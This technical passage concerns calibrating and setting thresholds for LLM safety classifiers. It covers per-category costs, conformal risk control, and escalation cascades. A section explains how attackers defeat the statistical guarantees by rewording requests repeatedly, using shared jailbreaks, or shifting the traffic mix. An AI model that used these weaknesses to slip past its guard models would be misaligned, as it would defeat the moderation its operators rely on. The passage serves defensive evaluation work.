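The highest of several calibrated scores underestimates the overall probability of harm when a text carries several independent risks, as the earlier example of two scores of 0.4 showed. The gap widens with more categories. For example, a text with an independent 5% risk under each of 14 rules has a 51% chance of breaking at least one.

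The highest score can also overestimate the probability that a text is harmful when categories overlap. Suppose 20 of 100 texts break both the hate rule and the harassment rule, and the other 80 break neither. The hate score is 0.5 for the 20 harmful texts and for 20 harmless ones. The harassment score is 0.5 for the harmful texts and for 20 different harmless ones. All other scores are 0. Both scores are calibrated, because each is 0.5 for 40 texts, half of which are harmful. But the highest score is 0.5 for 60 texts, and only a third of them are harmful.

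An operator can correct both errors by recalibrating the combined score. Platt scaling works here if the operator fits it to the highest score, with labels that record whether a text breaks any rule.

Category scores can also be inconsistent with each other. In OpenAI's example of a frame from a war film, "harassment/threatening" scores 0.0022 and "harassment" scores 0.0012. Threatening harassment is by definition a kind of harassment, so its true probability cannot be the higher of the two. Both scores are too small for this to matter here.

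### Different costs for different harms

Under the cost rule, harms that differ in severity need different thresholds. The threshold is 0.2 for insults if a miss is 4 times as bad as a false block, and 0.001 for weapons requests if a miss is 999 times as bad.

Separate thresholds ignore risks that add up. Suppose a miss is 9 times as bad as a false block for both hate and harassment, so both thresholds are 0.1. A text that scores 0.08 in each category passes both. Yet if the risks are independent and their costs add up, allowing the text has an expected cost of 2 × 0.08 × 9 = 1.44, while blocking it costs only 0.85. With p_c as the probability of a violation in category c and C_c as the cost of missing it, the full rule is to block when:

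sum of (p_c × C_c) ≥ (1 − probability of any violation) × C_block

The number of cases a classifier misses also depends on how common each harm is. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) takes the shares of several harms from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations: 5.93% for sexual content, 0.79% for violence and extremism, 0.14% for hate and 0.05% for self-harm. At a miss rate of 1% in every category, a million such conversations would include about 593 missed cases of sexual content and 5 of self-harm. Which of these two categories the operator should put more effort into depends on how bad a miss is in each.

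### How false blocks add up

Each additional category can also block harmless texts. If 14 categories each block 0.5% of harmless texts, together they block between 0.5%, if they all block the same texts, and 14 × 0.5% = 7%, if no two block the same text. If their errors are independent, the total is 1 − 0.995¹⁴ = 6.8%.

The table repeats the calculation for other category counts. The last column shows the highest false-block rate each category can have if the total must not exceed 1%.

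| Number of categories | Upper limit | If independent | Rate per category for a 1% total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (ShieldGemma's main harms) | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.25% |
| 13 (OpenAI's service) | 6.5% | 6.3% | 0.077% |
| 14 (Llama Guard 4) | 7.0% | 6.8% | 0.071% |
| 23 (NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety) | 11.5% | 10.9% | 0.043% |

The calculation applies to Llama Guard and Nemotron only if the operator runs them once per category, because their ordinary verdict covers all categories at once. More detailed policies make the problem worse. Kang and colleagues extracted more than 400 risk categories from published policies. A system that ran 400 independent checks, each with a 0.5% false positive rate, would block 87% of harmless texts.

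The categories do not need equal shares of the budget. With a 1% total, an operator could allow 0.35% for weapons and 0.05% for each of 13 other categories. The total is easier to check than each category's rate, because estimating an equal share of 0.071% with the same relative precision as the 1% total takes about 14 times as many harmless texts. The operator can therefore measure the combined rate directly and lower the category thresholds only while that rate stays within the budget.

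### Categories too rare to calibrate

Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled and threatening hate in 0.017%. At those rates, collecting 100 examples of each by random sampling would require labeling about 250,000 prompts for self-harm and 590,000 for threatening hate.

Curated datasets also have few examples in some harm categories. Inan and colleagues had 13,997 labeled prompts, of which 89 concerned self-harm. They kept a quarter of their data for evaluation, or about 22 of the self-harm prompts. If a guard catches 20 of 22, the 95% confidence interval for its recall is about 71% to 99%. Twenty-two examples are also too few to divide among ten bins to compare scores with observed frequencies. *Aegis2.0* (2025), which describes NVIDIA's safety dataset, leaves categories with fewer than 150 examples out of its distribution chart.

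Markov and colleagues collected rare examples faster by labeling a mix of random texts, texts that scored high in some category, and texts that scored close to 0.5. Self-harm made up 1.85% of the texts chosen this way, compared with 0.09% of a random sample from the same experiment, so 2,000 labels would yield about 37 examples instead of about 2. Without weights to correct for this selection, a fit on these labels would make self-harm look about 20 times as common as it is.

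Synthetic examples can fill gaps in the training data, and Markov and colleagues used GPT-3 to write some about self-harm. But they cannot be used to estimate how often real texts with a given score are harmful, because whoever generates the examples decides how many are harmful.

Pooling is another remedy. Instead of a separate correction for each category, the operator fits a version of Platt scaling in which all categories share the factor a and only the shift b differs:

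new score = sigmoid(a × g_c + b_c)

Here g_c is the logit gap for category c. For rare categories, the operator can also move b_c toward the average shift. A common method weights the category's own estimate by n / (n + k), where n is its number of harmful examples and k is a constant chosen on held-out data. With n = 20 and k = 50, the weight is 0.29. If the category's own estimate is −2.0 and the average is −0.5, the pooled shift is −0.93.

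A pooled correction assumes that the categories err in similar ways. Like the pooled calibration error that Hu reports, it can hide a category that errs in the opposite direction. Pooling a severe subcategory with its parent, such as threatening hate with hate, is probably safer than pooling it with sexual content. There seems to be no published test of this method on a guard model.

An operator with heavy traffic can also check only the scores near the threshold. If the self-harm threshold is 0.1, about 10 of 100 texts that score near 0.1 should be harmful. If 40 are harmful, the threshold is far too high. This check takes 100 labels instead of 250,000.

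### Measured differences between categories

Calibration by harm category has hardly been measured. In *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), OpenAI claims that the service's scores "now more accurately represent the probability" of a policy violation, but gives no calibration figures. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports only AUPRC, which measures ranking, for 13 categories. Oldfield and colleagues report ECE for their probes as a whole, but only accuracy for each type of harm. Hu and Lek and colleagues report calibration by benchmark, but each benchmark mixes several harms or covers one in its own way.

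The evidence on ranking is better. OpenAI reports the AUPRC of its 2022 and 2024 models on a public test set that it released:

| Category | 2022 model | 2024 model |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.970 | 0.950 |
| Sexual, involving minors | 0.764 | 0.872 |
| Hate | 0.797 | 0.790 |
| Hate, threatening | 0.727 | 0.711 |
| Violence | 0.737 | 0.875 |
| Violence, graphic | 0.606 | 0.822 |
| Self-harm | 0.807 | 0.841 |
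| Harassment | 0.619 | 0.832 |

Every severe subcategory has a lower AUPRC than its parent category, including those that only the 2024 model covers. Threatening harassment has the lowest, at 0.637. Some of this gap arises because severe examples are rarer, which lowers AUPRC even when the classifier ranks examples equally well. Still, a threshold gives the worst combination of precision and recall in the categories where a miss is likely to be most serious.

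Harsh and colleagues measured recall by category for 14 guards, using their ordinary verdicts. The table shows four of them.

| Guard | Suicide and self-harm | Violence | Hate | Sexual | Harassment | Threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (4B) | 97.7% | 98.0% | 89.2% | 89.1% | 77.8% | 72.6% |
| WildGuard (7B) | 96.0% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 72.9% | 70.4% | 57.7% |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | 96.0% | 69.7% | 65.0% | 64.3% | 16.5% | 34.3% |
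| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 81.5% | 80.7% | 32.8% | 29.7% | 18.6% | 20.5% |
| Average of all 14 | 78% | 71% | 62% | 59% | 54% | 43% |

The examples for different harm categories come from different sources, which may partly explain why Llama Guard 4 appears to need a much lower threshold for threats than for violence. All the self-harm examples are from BeaverTails, which people labeled, while the harassment and threat examples come mostly from the automatically labeled web text. ShieldGemma has a policy against harassment but still missed 83.5% of these examples, probably because many are insults that the policy does not cover.

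The harmless texts have no categories, so the study gives no false-block rate for any single category. We therefore can't tell whether a lower threshold for threats would catch more of them without blocking too many harmless texts. Nobody seems to have published the best threshold for each category of a current guard model.

### Overlapping and missing categories

Some texts belong to several categories. In ShieldGemma's test data, 141 of about 1,830 harmful examples had labels for more than one harm. GPT-4 labeled 76% of the hate-speech examples as harassment too, which the ShieldGemma Team considers a weakness in distinguishing harms. This confusion makes no difference to an operator who blocks both categories, but it matters more if the categories lead to different actions, such as showing a helpline for self-harm.

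Overlap between categories affects how an operator should count errors. Inan and colleagues describe two methods. One-versus-all treats every text outside a category as a negative, so flagging a hate text as harassment counts as an error. One-versus-benign uses only harmless texts as negatives, which matches the false-block rate of a system that blocks every category. They warn that one-versus-benign can give optimistic results because it removes the hardest negatives.

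Annotators also disagree about the category. *Aegis2.0* assigns each example the category that most annotators chose and breaks ties at random. It also counts the examples that at least one annotator put in each category. The two methods give different category frequencies, so a harassment score calibrated to one would be miscalibrated for the other.

Adjusting thresholds cannot make up for a missing category. ShieldGemma, for example, missed harmful content that its policies did not cover. Llama Guard was trained to answer "safe" when the prompt omits the violated category, so an operator who deletes a category from the prompt should expect low scores for that harm. OpenAI's moderation service had no category for advice on crimes such as shoplifting until 2024.

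A score of 0 may mean only that the service did not check for that category of harm. When OpenAI's moderation service receives an image without text, it returns 0 for every category that does not support images, including sexual content involving minors. An operator should record these zeros as missing values, because a program that treats them as probabilities will count the image as certainly harmless in those categories.

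## Thresholds with statistical guarantees

A threshold chosen on a labeled sample may produce higher error rates on future traffic than it did on that sample. Some statistical methods set the threshold so that an error rate on future traffic stays below a target, such as 1%. Most build on conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began developing in the late 1990s.

### Which error rate the guarantee covers

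Each guarantee limits one particular error rate, and a limit of "1% harm" could refer to any of these:

- The miss rate is the share of harmful texts that the system allows.
- The missed share of traffic is the number of harmful texts allowed, divided by the number of all texts. It equals the prevalence times the miss rate.
- The harmful share of allowed texts is the number of harmful texts allowed, divided by the number of texts allowed.

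Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful. A guard misses 20 of them and blocks 495 of the 9,900 harmless requests, so it allows 9,425 requests in total.

| Quantity | With the guard | Without a guard |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 20 / 100 = 20% | 100% |
| Missed share of traffic | 20 / 10,000 = 0.20% | 1% |
| Harmful share of allowed texts | 20 / 9,425 = 0.21% | 1% |

If at most 1% of requests are harmful, an operator can guarantee that harmful requests that get through make up at most 1% of traffic, even with the guard switched off. An operator can also meet a limit on the false-block rate by blocking nothing. Of the three kinds of guarantee, only a limit on the miss rate, the share of harmful requests that get through, requires the guard to catch anything.

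### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a general method for choosing such thresholds. To limit the miss rate, the operator takes these steps:

1. Collect n harmful texts that played no part in training the guard and that come from the same source as future harmful texts.
2. Score them with the guard.
3. For each possible threshold, count the misses, meaning the texts that score below it.
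4. Choose the highest threshold at which (misses + 1) / (n + 1) is at most the target.

For example, an operator has 19 harmful texts and a target of 10%. The three lowest scores are 0.02, 0.06 and 0.11. A threshold of 0.06 misses one text, and (1 + 1) / (19 + 1) is 10%. Any higher threshold misses at least two texts, which gives 15% or more, so the operator chooses 0.06.

This works because, if the next harmful text comes from the same source as the 19, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The guard misses it only if it takes one of the two lowest places, which has a 2 in 20 chance, or 10%. The 1 in the numerator counts the new text as a miss in advance. If no scores are tied, the average miss rate is at most 1 / (n + 1) below the target, so the method isn't much stricter than it needs to be.

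A 1% target requires at least 99 harmful examples. With 98, even a threshold that misses none of them gives 1/99, which is above 1%, so no threshold qualifies and the method blocks everything by default. With 99 examples, the threshold is the lowest score among them.

Kezins and colleagues set their stricter threshold at the lowest score among 100 harmful statements. By the same reasoning, its average miss rate on similar statements is at most 1/101, which still allows about 99 misses among 10,000 statements.

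The method can also weight misses by severity. An operator might give a missed weapons recipe a loss of 1 and a missed insult a loss of 0.1, and replace the number of misses in the formula with the sum of these losses. The loss need only have an upper limit and never rise when the threshold falls. The share of allowed texts that are harmful breaks the second condition, because a lower threshold may block mostly harmless texts and so raise that share. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition the method can miss its target by almost any amount.

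### Average guarantees and high-probability bounds

The 10% in the example is an average over all the samples the operator might have drawn. A sample may by chance contain no low-scoring harmful texts, which makes the threshold too high. If an operator sets the threshold at the lowest of 99 scores, the true miss rate has a 37% chance (0.99⁹⁹) of exceeding 1% and a 5% chance of exceeding 3%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on software that marks polyps in medical images, with a limit of 10% on the share of polyp pixels it misses. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the miss rate averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. The average was within the limit, but the rate must have exceeded 10% on roughly 45% of the splits. Some of this spread comes from the test images rather than the threshold.

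A high-probability bound limits the chance of drawing a misleading sample. If the true miss rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no misses in n harmful examples would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. An operator who sets the threshold at the lowest of 299 harmful scores can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is at most 1%.

| Limit on the miss rate | Harmful examples needed, average guarantee | Harmful examples needed, 95% confidence |
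|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

These are minimum sizes, and they allow no misses in the sample. With 1,000 harmful examples and a limit of 1%, the average guarantee allows nine misses and the high-probability bound allows four. The bound therefore gives a lower threshold and more false blocks.

If 0.1% of traffic is harmful, finding 299 harmful examples takes about 299,000 random requests. Using harmful texts that the guard has already flagged would make the threshold too high, because those texts all have high scores and the sample would leave out the texts that the guard is most likely to miss.

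### ConformalGuard: a limit on false blocks

*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) limits the false-block rate among legitimate emails. It scores an incoming email, counts how many of 2,000 legitimate emails score at least as high, adds 1 and divides by 2,001. The filter acts on the email if the result is at most 1%, which means that no more than 19 of the legitimate emails score at least as high. In the test, 29% of the harmful emails were phishing and 71% were spam.

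The team compared this rule with ordinary thresholds tuned on a separate validation set for the same 1% limit. The scores came from a fine-tuned BERT model and from two general models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, prompted for a probability.

| Model | Distinct scores | False blocks, ordinary threshold | False blocks, conformal | Recall, ordinary threshold | Recall, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
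| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

Temperature scaling and isotonic regression changed nothing for Claude and GPT-4o. Each model produced only 10 or 11 distinct scores, so the threshold fell between the same two scores before and after either correction.

It is less clear that the conformal rule itself caused Claude's improvement. A threshold that blocks 4% of legitimate emails would have blocked about 68 of the 1,705 in the validation set, while a 1% limit allows 17. Chance can't explain that difference. The ordinary tuning probably put the threshold on a score that many emails share and blocked them all. A tuning procedure that counted tied emails correctly would probably have found the same threshold as the conformal rule. Bista and colleagues acknowledge that the conformal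 rule only selects among existing thresholds and doesn't improve the ranking.

One threshold on GPT-4o's scores gives 0.1% false blocks and the next gives 1.5%, so keeping false blocks within the 1% limit means missing 44% of the harmful emails. Averaging three randomly sampled scores per email raised the number of distinct scores to 105 and the recall to 73.2%, with 0.5% false blocks. Breaking ties at random gave a recall of 80.0%, but 17.2% of the decisions depended on the random draw, so the same email could pass one day and be blocked the next.

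### Online safety monitoring: a limit on false alarms per reply

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks a chatbot's output as it is being written and raises an alarm as soon as a safety score crosses the threshold. Its main guarantee limits the share of safe outputs that ever trigger an alarm. The limit applies to each whole reply or conversation, so false blocks don't add up as they do when a guard such as ResponseGuard checks every sentence.

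An average guarantee and a high-probability bound both kept false alarms within the limit on two sets of harmful and harmless conversations. Recall depended on the classifier. A small model trained to detect harm word by word caught nearly all the harmful replies in one set. On the other set, where people had tried to provoke a chatbot, Llama Guard's recall stayed below 80%.

The paper's appendix describes the same method for the miss rate, but tests it on mathematical reasoning, where a miss is a wrong solution that raises no alarm. The miss rate stayed within its limit, but when the limit was strict, the monitor raised many false alarms on correct solutions, especially for Claude Haiku 4.5, which solves 90% of the problems.

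### C-SafeGen: a limit on the guard's own score

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) describes a system that checks a reply one claim at a time. If a guard model rates a claim as too risky, the system goes back to the end of the last accepted claim and generates a new continuation. A high-probability bound limits the average unsafe score over all the replies the system produces.

That score comes from the guard model, not from human labels, so a harmful reply that the guard scores at 0.02 adds only 0.02 to the measured risk. Regenerating claims until the guard accepts them makes this worse, because the harmful replies that remain are the ones the guard fails to recognize. The bound therefore limits harm only if the guard's scores are calibrated on the replies that get through, which the method does not check.

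In tests on two sets of harmful requests with attack text added to the prompts, every configuration that the method certified for a limit of 0.10 stayed below it. This confirms the statistics, but the tests measured harm with the guard's scores.

### CORA: a limit on harmful actions among all proposed actions

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to an AI agent that operates a phone. One model scores the risk of each tap or text entry the agent proposes, and the system executes actions that score at or below a threshold. For the rest, a second model decides whether to ask the user, make the agent reconsider, or stop.

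The formula adds 1 to the number of harmful actions that the system executed in the labeled sample, then divides by the number of all proposed actions plus 1. It therefore limits executed harmful actions as a share of all proposed actions. The paper's text makes a stronger claim, that a 1% limit means at most 1% of the actions the agent takes on its own are harmful. If the agent proposes 1,000 actions and the system executes 200 of them, 10 of which are harmful, the formula gives about 1%, but 5% of the executed actions are harmful.

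The distinction affects how much the results show. On 150 tasks designed to lead to harm, the agent had a harm rate of 4.37% with CORA, while the phone agent AutoGLM had a rate of 3.58% without any safeguard. If this rate also counts all proposed actions, then even without a controller AutoGLM would meet the 5% limit that Feng and colleagues used in their ablation tests. CORA's clearer advantage is that it intervened correctly far more often, reaching the right outcome on 79.8% of these tasks, compared with 44.4% for AutoGLM.

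None of these four applications limits the miss rate on harmful content.

### Why the guarantee fails against attackers

The argument for conformal risk control has few premises:

1. The operator finalizes the guard before scoring the labeled harmful texts.
2. The labeled harmful texts and the next harmful text are exchangeable, meaning that they come from the same source and their order carries no information.
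3. The next harmful text is therefore equally likely to take any place in the ranking.
4. The threshold lets through only the lowest places, and these make up at most the target share.
5. The average miss rate is therefore at most the target.

The guarantee holds even when the guard's scores are miscalibrated or rank inputs no better than chance. This is the method's main attraction, since guard scores are often miscalibrated.

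The guarantee is also an average over texts. Suppose 90% of harmful requests are in English, and the guard misses 0.1% of those and 9.1% of the rest. The overall miss rate is 1%, which meets the target, but harmful requests in other languages get past the guard 91 times as often as those in English.

The second premise is the weak one, because attackers don't draw requests at random. An attacker who can see whether a request got through can keep rewording it until it does. Even if each rewording had only a 1% chance of passing, independently of the others, 100 attempts would give the attacker a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Real attackers also learn from each failure and share the wordings that work, and the classifier's miss rate on a shared jailbreak can be close to 100%.

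How far the error rate can rise depends on how much of the traffic changes. Bista and colleagues give a formula for legitimate emails that applies equally to harmful texts. If the new texts differ from the sample by a total variation distance of ε, the error rate can rise to the target plus ε. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two sources give to the same event. Suppose a new jailbreak that always works accounts for 20% of harmful requests, while the guard still misses 1% of the others. The miss rate is then 0.8 × 1% + 20% = 20.8%, just under the limit of 1% + 20% = 21%.

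Ordinary changes in traffic can also break the guarantee. Bista and colleagues chose a threshold for BERT using legitimate emails from one collection, with a 1% limit on false blocks. When they tested it on another collection, the false-block rate was 2.1%. A limit on false blocks is still safer than a limit on misses because harmless users don't try to get blocked. An attacker who rewords a phishing email changes how often the filter catches phishing but not how often it blocks legitimate mail, unless the attacker can also tamper with the labeled sample.

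### Weighting the sample

An operator who knows how the traffic differs from the sample can give more weight to the kinds of text that are underrepresented in the sample. Each text's weight is its kind's share of the traffic divided by that kind's share of the sample.

For example, a sample has 100 harmful texts in English and 100 in Spanish, but 80% of the harmful traffic is in Spanish. The weights are 0.4 for English and 1.6 for Spanish. At some threshold, the guard misses one English and eight Spanish texts. Without weights, (9 + 1) / 201 is just under 5%, so the threshold meets a 5% target. With weights, the calculation for a new Spanish text is:

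(1 × 0.4 + 8 × 1.6 + 1.6) / (100 × 0.4 + 100 × 1.6 + 1.6) = 7.3%

The operator therefore needs a lower threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that computing the threshold from weighted calibration examples restores the guarantee if the weights are correct and if texts of a given kind are as likely to be harmful as before. CORA's version weights actions by how often people use each app and caps the weights to keep them stable, which makes the guarantee approximate.

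Weighting handles changes in the mix of familiar texts, but not an attack missing from the sample, because there is no example to give more weight to.

### Updating the threshold over time

Another option is to adjust the threshold continuously, lowering it a little after each miss and raising it a little otherwise. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested this approach on language models that extract names or answer questions, withholding answers with low confidence scores. The goal was to keep errors to at most 10% of the answers given, which corresponds to limiting the share of harmful texts among those a safety classifier allows.

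When the data changed gradually, updating worked well. In one test, a fixed threshold broke the limit in 15 of 25 cases and an updated one in only 1. When Kotte chose the threshold on one dataset and used it on another, both kinds of threshold broke the limit in 14 of 16 cases, whatever the size of the updates. (As printed, the update formula moves the threshold in the wrong direction. This is probably a misprint, because updating did help when the change was gradual.)

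A monitor that withheld answers whenever it couldn't confirm that the limit was met had no violations in the same 16 cases. But it required feedback on whether every answer was right, including the ones it withheld. Kotte proves that a method that receives feedback only on the answers it gives can't guarantee the limit under arbitrary changes unless it gives no answers.

A guard model's operator usually has even less information, because most harmful requests that get through go unreported. Labels also take time to collect, and an attacker can change methods before the next update.

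### Putting attacks in the sample

The operator can also include jailbreaks among the labeled harmful texts. The guarantee then covers future attacks that resemble them, in the same proportions. Kang and colleagues did this when they tested C-SafeGen, adding attack text to harmful requests. However, they optimized that text to make the chatbot comply, so the sample didn't represent attacks designed to deceive the guard.

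Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a stronger guarantee for attackers who can choose from a known set of changes. For each labeled text, the operator scores every version in the set and keeps the lowest score. With 99 harmful texts, 50 rewordings of each and a 1% target, the threshold is the lowest of 4,950 scores. On average, at most 1% of harmful requests then get through, even if the attacker tries all 50 rewordings. The guarantee doesn't cover changes outside the set, and the much lower threshold blocks more harmless texts.

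### Protecting the worst-case group

An operator can protect against unknown changes in the mix of harms or languages by calculating a threshold for each group separately and using the lowest. The miss rate then meets the target in every group, and so in any mixture of them, even if attackers switch to the harm that the guard recognizes least.

A guarantee for each group requires enough harmful examples in that group. A 1% target takes at least 99 examples per category, or 1,386 for 14 harm categories, and some categories are so rare that 99 are hard to find. One group with poor scores also lowers the threshold for all the others, although an operator with a score for each category can set separate thresholds. The guarantee does not cover harms outside these groups.

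### Valid guarantees that block nearly everything

A guarantee on the miss rate does not limit false blocks. A guard with random scores would have to block 99% of all texts to catch 99% of harmful ones. Better guards block fewer harmless texts at the same miss rate, but they can still block many. The table shows the false-block rate at three limits on the miss rate, calculated using the bell-curve assumption behind d′. The second row uses Meta's error rates for Llama Guard 4 on English responses, and the third uses the invented guard that catches 90% of harmful requests and blocks 1% of harmless ones.

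| Guard | Miss rate of 10% | Miss rate of 5% | Miss rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores (d′ = 0) | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| Llama Guard 4 (d′ = 1.7) | 33% | 47% | 73% |
| Invented guard (d′ = 3.6) | 1% | 2.5% | 10% |

Under these assumptions, an operator could guarantee that Llama Guard 4 misses only 1% of harmful responses, but the classifier would then block nearly three-quarters of the harmless ones.

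A limit on the harmful share of allowed texts can also force heavy blocking, even with a perfect guard. Let μ be the share of all texts that are harmful, α the limit, and b the share of texts that the system blocks. The harmful texts among those allowed make up at most α(1 − b) of the total, and the blocked texts can contain at most b. Therefore μ ≤ α(1 − b) + b, and solving for b gives:

b ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

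If 20% of requests are harmful and the limit is 1%, the system has to block at least 19% of all requests. With random scores, the allowed texts would be harmful as often as the blocked ones, so the system would have to block everything. Kotte reports that a 72-billion-parameter model got 24% of a name-extraction task wrong, so a 10% limit would require it to withhold at least 15.6% of its answers. If μ is below the limit, as with most ordinary chatbot traffic, the formula requires no blocking.

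An operator can measure the false-block rate on harmless texts at the chosen threshold before deployment to see whether the guarantee would block too many of them. When the limit is on false blocks instead, Bista and colleagues recommend rejecting a classifier if its recall at that limit is too low. By that standard, they would not use GPT-4o's single scores for a 1% limit.

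## Passing uncertain cases to a stronger classifier or a person

When a guard can meet a limit on misses only by blocking many harmless texts, the operator can pass uncertain cases to a more accurate classifier or to a person. This is called escalation, and a system of classifiers arranged this way is a cascade. A cascade saves money because the expensive stage judges only a small part of the traffic. But a text that the cheap stage misjudges with high confidence never reaches the expensive one.

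### Two thresholds and what they cost

The usual cascade has two thresholds. The system allows texts that score below the lower one, blocks texts that score above the upper one, and escalates everything in between. With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8, the guard in the ten-prompt example blocks two prompts, allows three and escalates five. Those five include the Linux question (0.78) and the threatening note (0.38), the only two prompts the guard gets wrong at a threshold of 0.5, so a perfect second stage would leave no errors.

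If the cheap stage costs c per text, the strong stage costs C, and the system escalates a share e of the texts, then:

average cost = c + e × C

If the first stage costs 1 unit per text, the strong stage costs 50, and the first stage escalates 5% of texts, the average cost per text is 1 + 0.05 × 50 = 3.5 units. That is 7% of the cost of using the strong stage on everything.

The same design limits recall. If the cheap stage confidently allows 4% of harmful texts and the strong stage catches 95% of the rest, overall recall is 0.96 × 0.95 = 91.2%. Even a perfect strong stage could not raise it above 96%. Used alone, the strong stage would have caught between 91.2% and 95.2% of harmful texts, depending on how many of the 4% it would have recognized.

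The cost rule for a single threshold can also be used to set two. Let E be the cost of escalating a text, and assume that the strong stage is always right. The system should allow a text when p × C_miss is less than E, and block it when (1 − p) × C_block is less than E. If a false block costs 1, a miss costs 9 and escalation costs 0.05, the system allows texts below 0.0056, blocks those above 0.95 and escalates the rest. The escalated range extends closer to 0 than to 1 because a miss costs more than a false block. As with a single threshold, these values apply only to calibrated scores.

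### Why the cheap stage must rank its own errors

Recalibration helps the operator place the thresholds, but it can't improve the choice of which cases to escalate. Suppose the first classifier wrongly allows a phishing email with 0.99 confidence and correctly allows a soup recipe with 0.95 confidence. Temperature scaling keeps verdicts in the same order of confidence, so the recipe is ahead of the email in the review queue at every temperature. Escalating scores between 0.35 and 0.65 at a temperature of 5 is the same as escalating raw scores between 0.04 and 0.96.

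Hu measures this ranking with the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC). He sorts the verdicts by confidence, calculates the error rate among the most confident 1%, 2% and so on, and averages these rates. If confidence contained no information about errors, the AURC would equal the overall error rate. The last two columns are calculated from his results.

| Guard | ECE | AURC | Overall error rate | AURC ÷ error rate |
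|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis (7B) | 7.6% | 0.083 | 0.177 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 9.2% | 0.069 | 0.120 | 0.58 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 15.5% | 0.094 | 0.197 | 0.48 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 17.8% | 0.174 | 0.270 | 0.64 |

Llama Guard 3 has twice the calibration error of Aegis, but its confidence scores separate its errors from its correct predictions about as well as Aegis's do. WildGuard has the lowest area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), mainly because it makes the fewest errors. The ratios are rough because each figure is an average over six benchmarks.

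Work on tabular data supports the same distinction. In *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026) trained a small classifier to decide which cases a simple model could handle in place of an accurate but slower one. Recalibrating the classifier cut its ECE from 0.18 to 0.06 but changed the share of cases sent to the simple model by at most 2.5 percentage points.

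They also derive how good the ranking has to be. Let π be the share of cases that the simple model handles well enough, and α the highest acceptable share of bad cases among those it receives. Some threshold meets the limit only if, at that threshold:

(share of good cases routed) / (share of bad cases routed) ≥ (1 − π)(1 − α) / (πα)

If the simple model is good enough on 95% of cases and the limit is 1%, the ratio must be at least 5.2. At a limit of 5%, the ratio only has to be 1, which random routing achieves. The method guarantees the limit with high probability only if the cases are exchangeable, so an attacker can break this guarantee in the same way as the conformal guarantees.

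### SafeRoute: learning where the larger guard helps

Escalation improves a verdict only if the small guard is wrong and the large guard is right. Two texts can score 0.6 on the small guard even though the large guard judges one correctly and the other incorrectly. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *SafeRoute* that a small model, even if perfectly calibrated, cannot predict which texts a larger one will judge correctly.

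One study paired the 1-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama Guard 3. In one example, a user asks how to dispose of a body in the video game *Hitman*. The small guard labels the exchange harmful, while the large one correctly labels it safe. On the WildGuardMix test set, the small guard has an F1 of 0.670 and the large one 0.705. A hypothetical "oracle" that switches to the large guard only where this corrects an error gets 0.810 while using the large guard on 5.09% of texts. It beats the large guard because it keeps the small guard's correct verdicts where the large one is wrong. No real system can match the oracle, because it needs the correct labels to decide when to switch.

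SafeRoute is a small neural network trained to approximate the oracle. It reads the activations that the small guard has already computed at the last token, so it adds little computation. Its training label is 1 if the small guard is wrong and the large one is right, and 0 otherwise. Few texts have the label 1, so the team used a language model to write seven paraphrases of each example.

Lee and colleagues compared SafeRoute with a simple rule that escalates a text whenever the entropy of the small guard's verdict exceeds 0.5 bits (a score between 0.11 and 0.89). The table gives each method's F1 for picking the texts worth escalating, averaged over six benchmarks.

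| Method | Routing F1 |
|---|---|
| SafeRoute | 0.496 |
| Uncertainty, original scores | 0.347 |
| Uncertainty after contextual calibration | 0.295 |
| Uncertainty after batch calibration | 0.202 |
| Uncertainty after temperature scaling | 0.166 |

Temperature scaling probably did so badly because it softened the scores while the cut-off stayed at 0.5 bits, so the rule escalated many more texts. Moving the cut-off could restore the original result. The fairer comparison is therefore 0.496 against 0.347. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, however, the uncertainty rule did better, with 0.417 against 0.350.

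A router with an F1 near 0.5 also misses much of the oracle's gain. Suppose 51 of 1,000 texts are worth escalating and the router has 50% precision and recall. It would escalate 51 texts, but only about 25 of them would be worth escalating.

### GuardChain and COGNIT-Guard: cheap stages that cost more than they seem

Majhi and colleagues built a three-stage cascade called GuardChain. A filter first looks for known attack patterns. A classifier based on word and character counts then scores the remaining prompts, blocking those above 0.65 and allowing those below 0.35. The uncertain prompts in between go to a small neural network, Mamba-130M. The table compares F1 scores.

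| Prompts | Reached the network | Word-count classifier alone | Network alone | GuardChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar sources | 1.9% | 0.968 | 0.960 | 0.911 |
| Distorted spelling | 3.8% | 0.948 | 0.927 | 0.942 |
| New sources | 20.3% | 0.412 | 0.981 | 0.573 |

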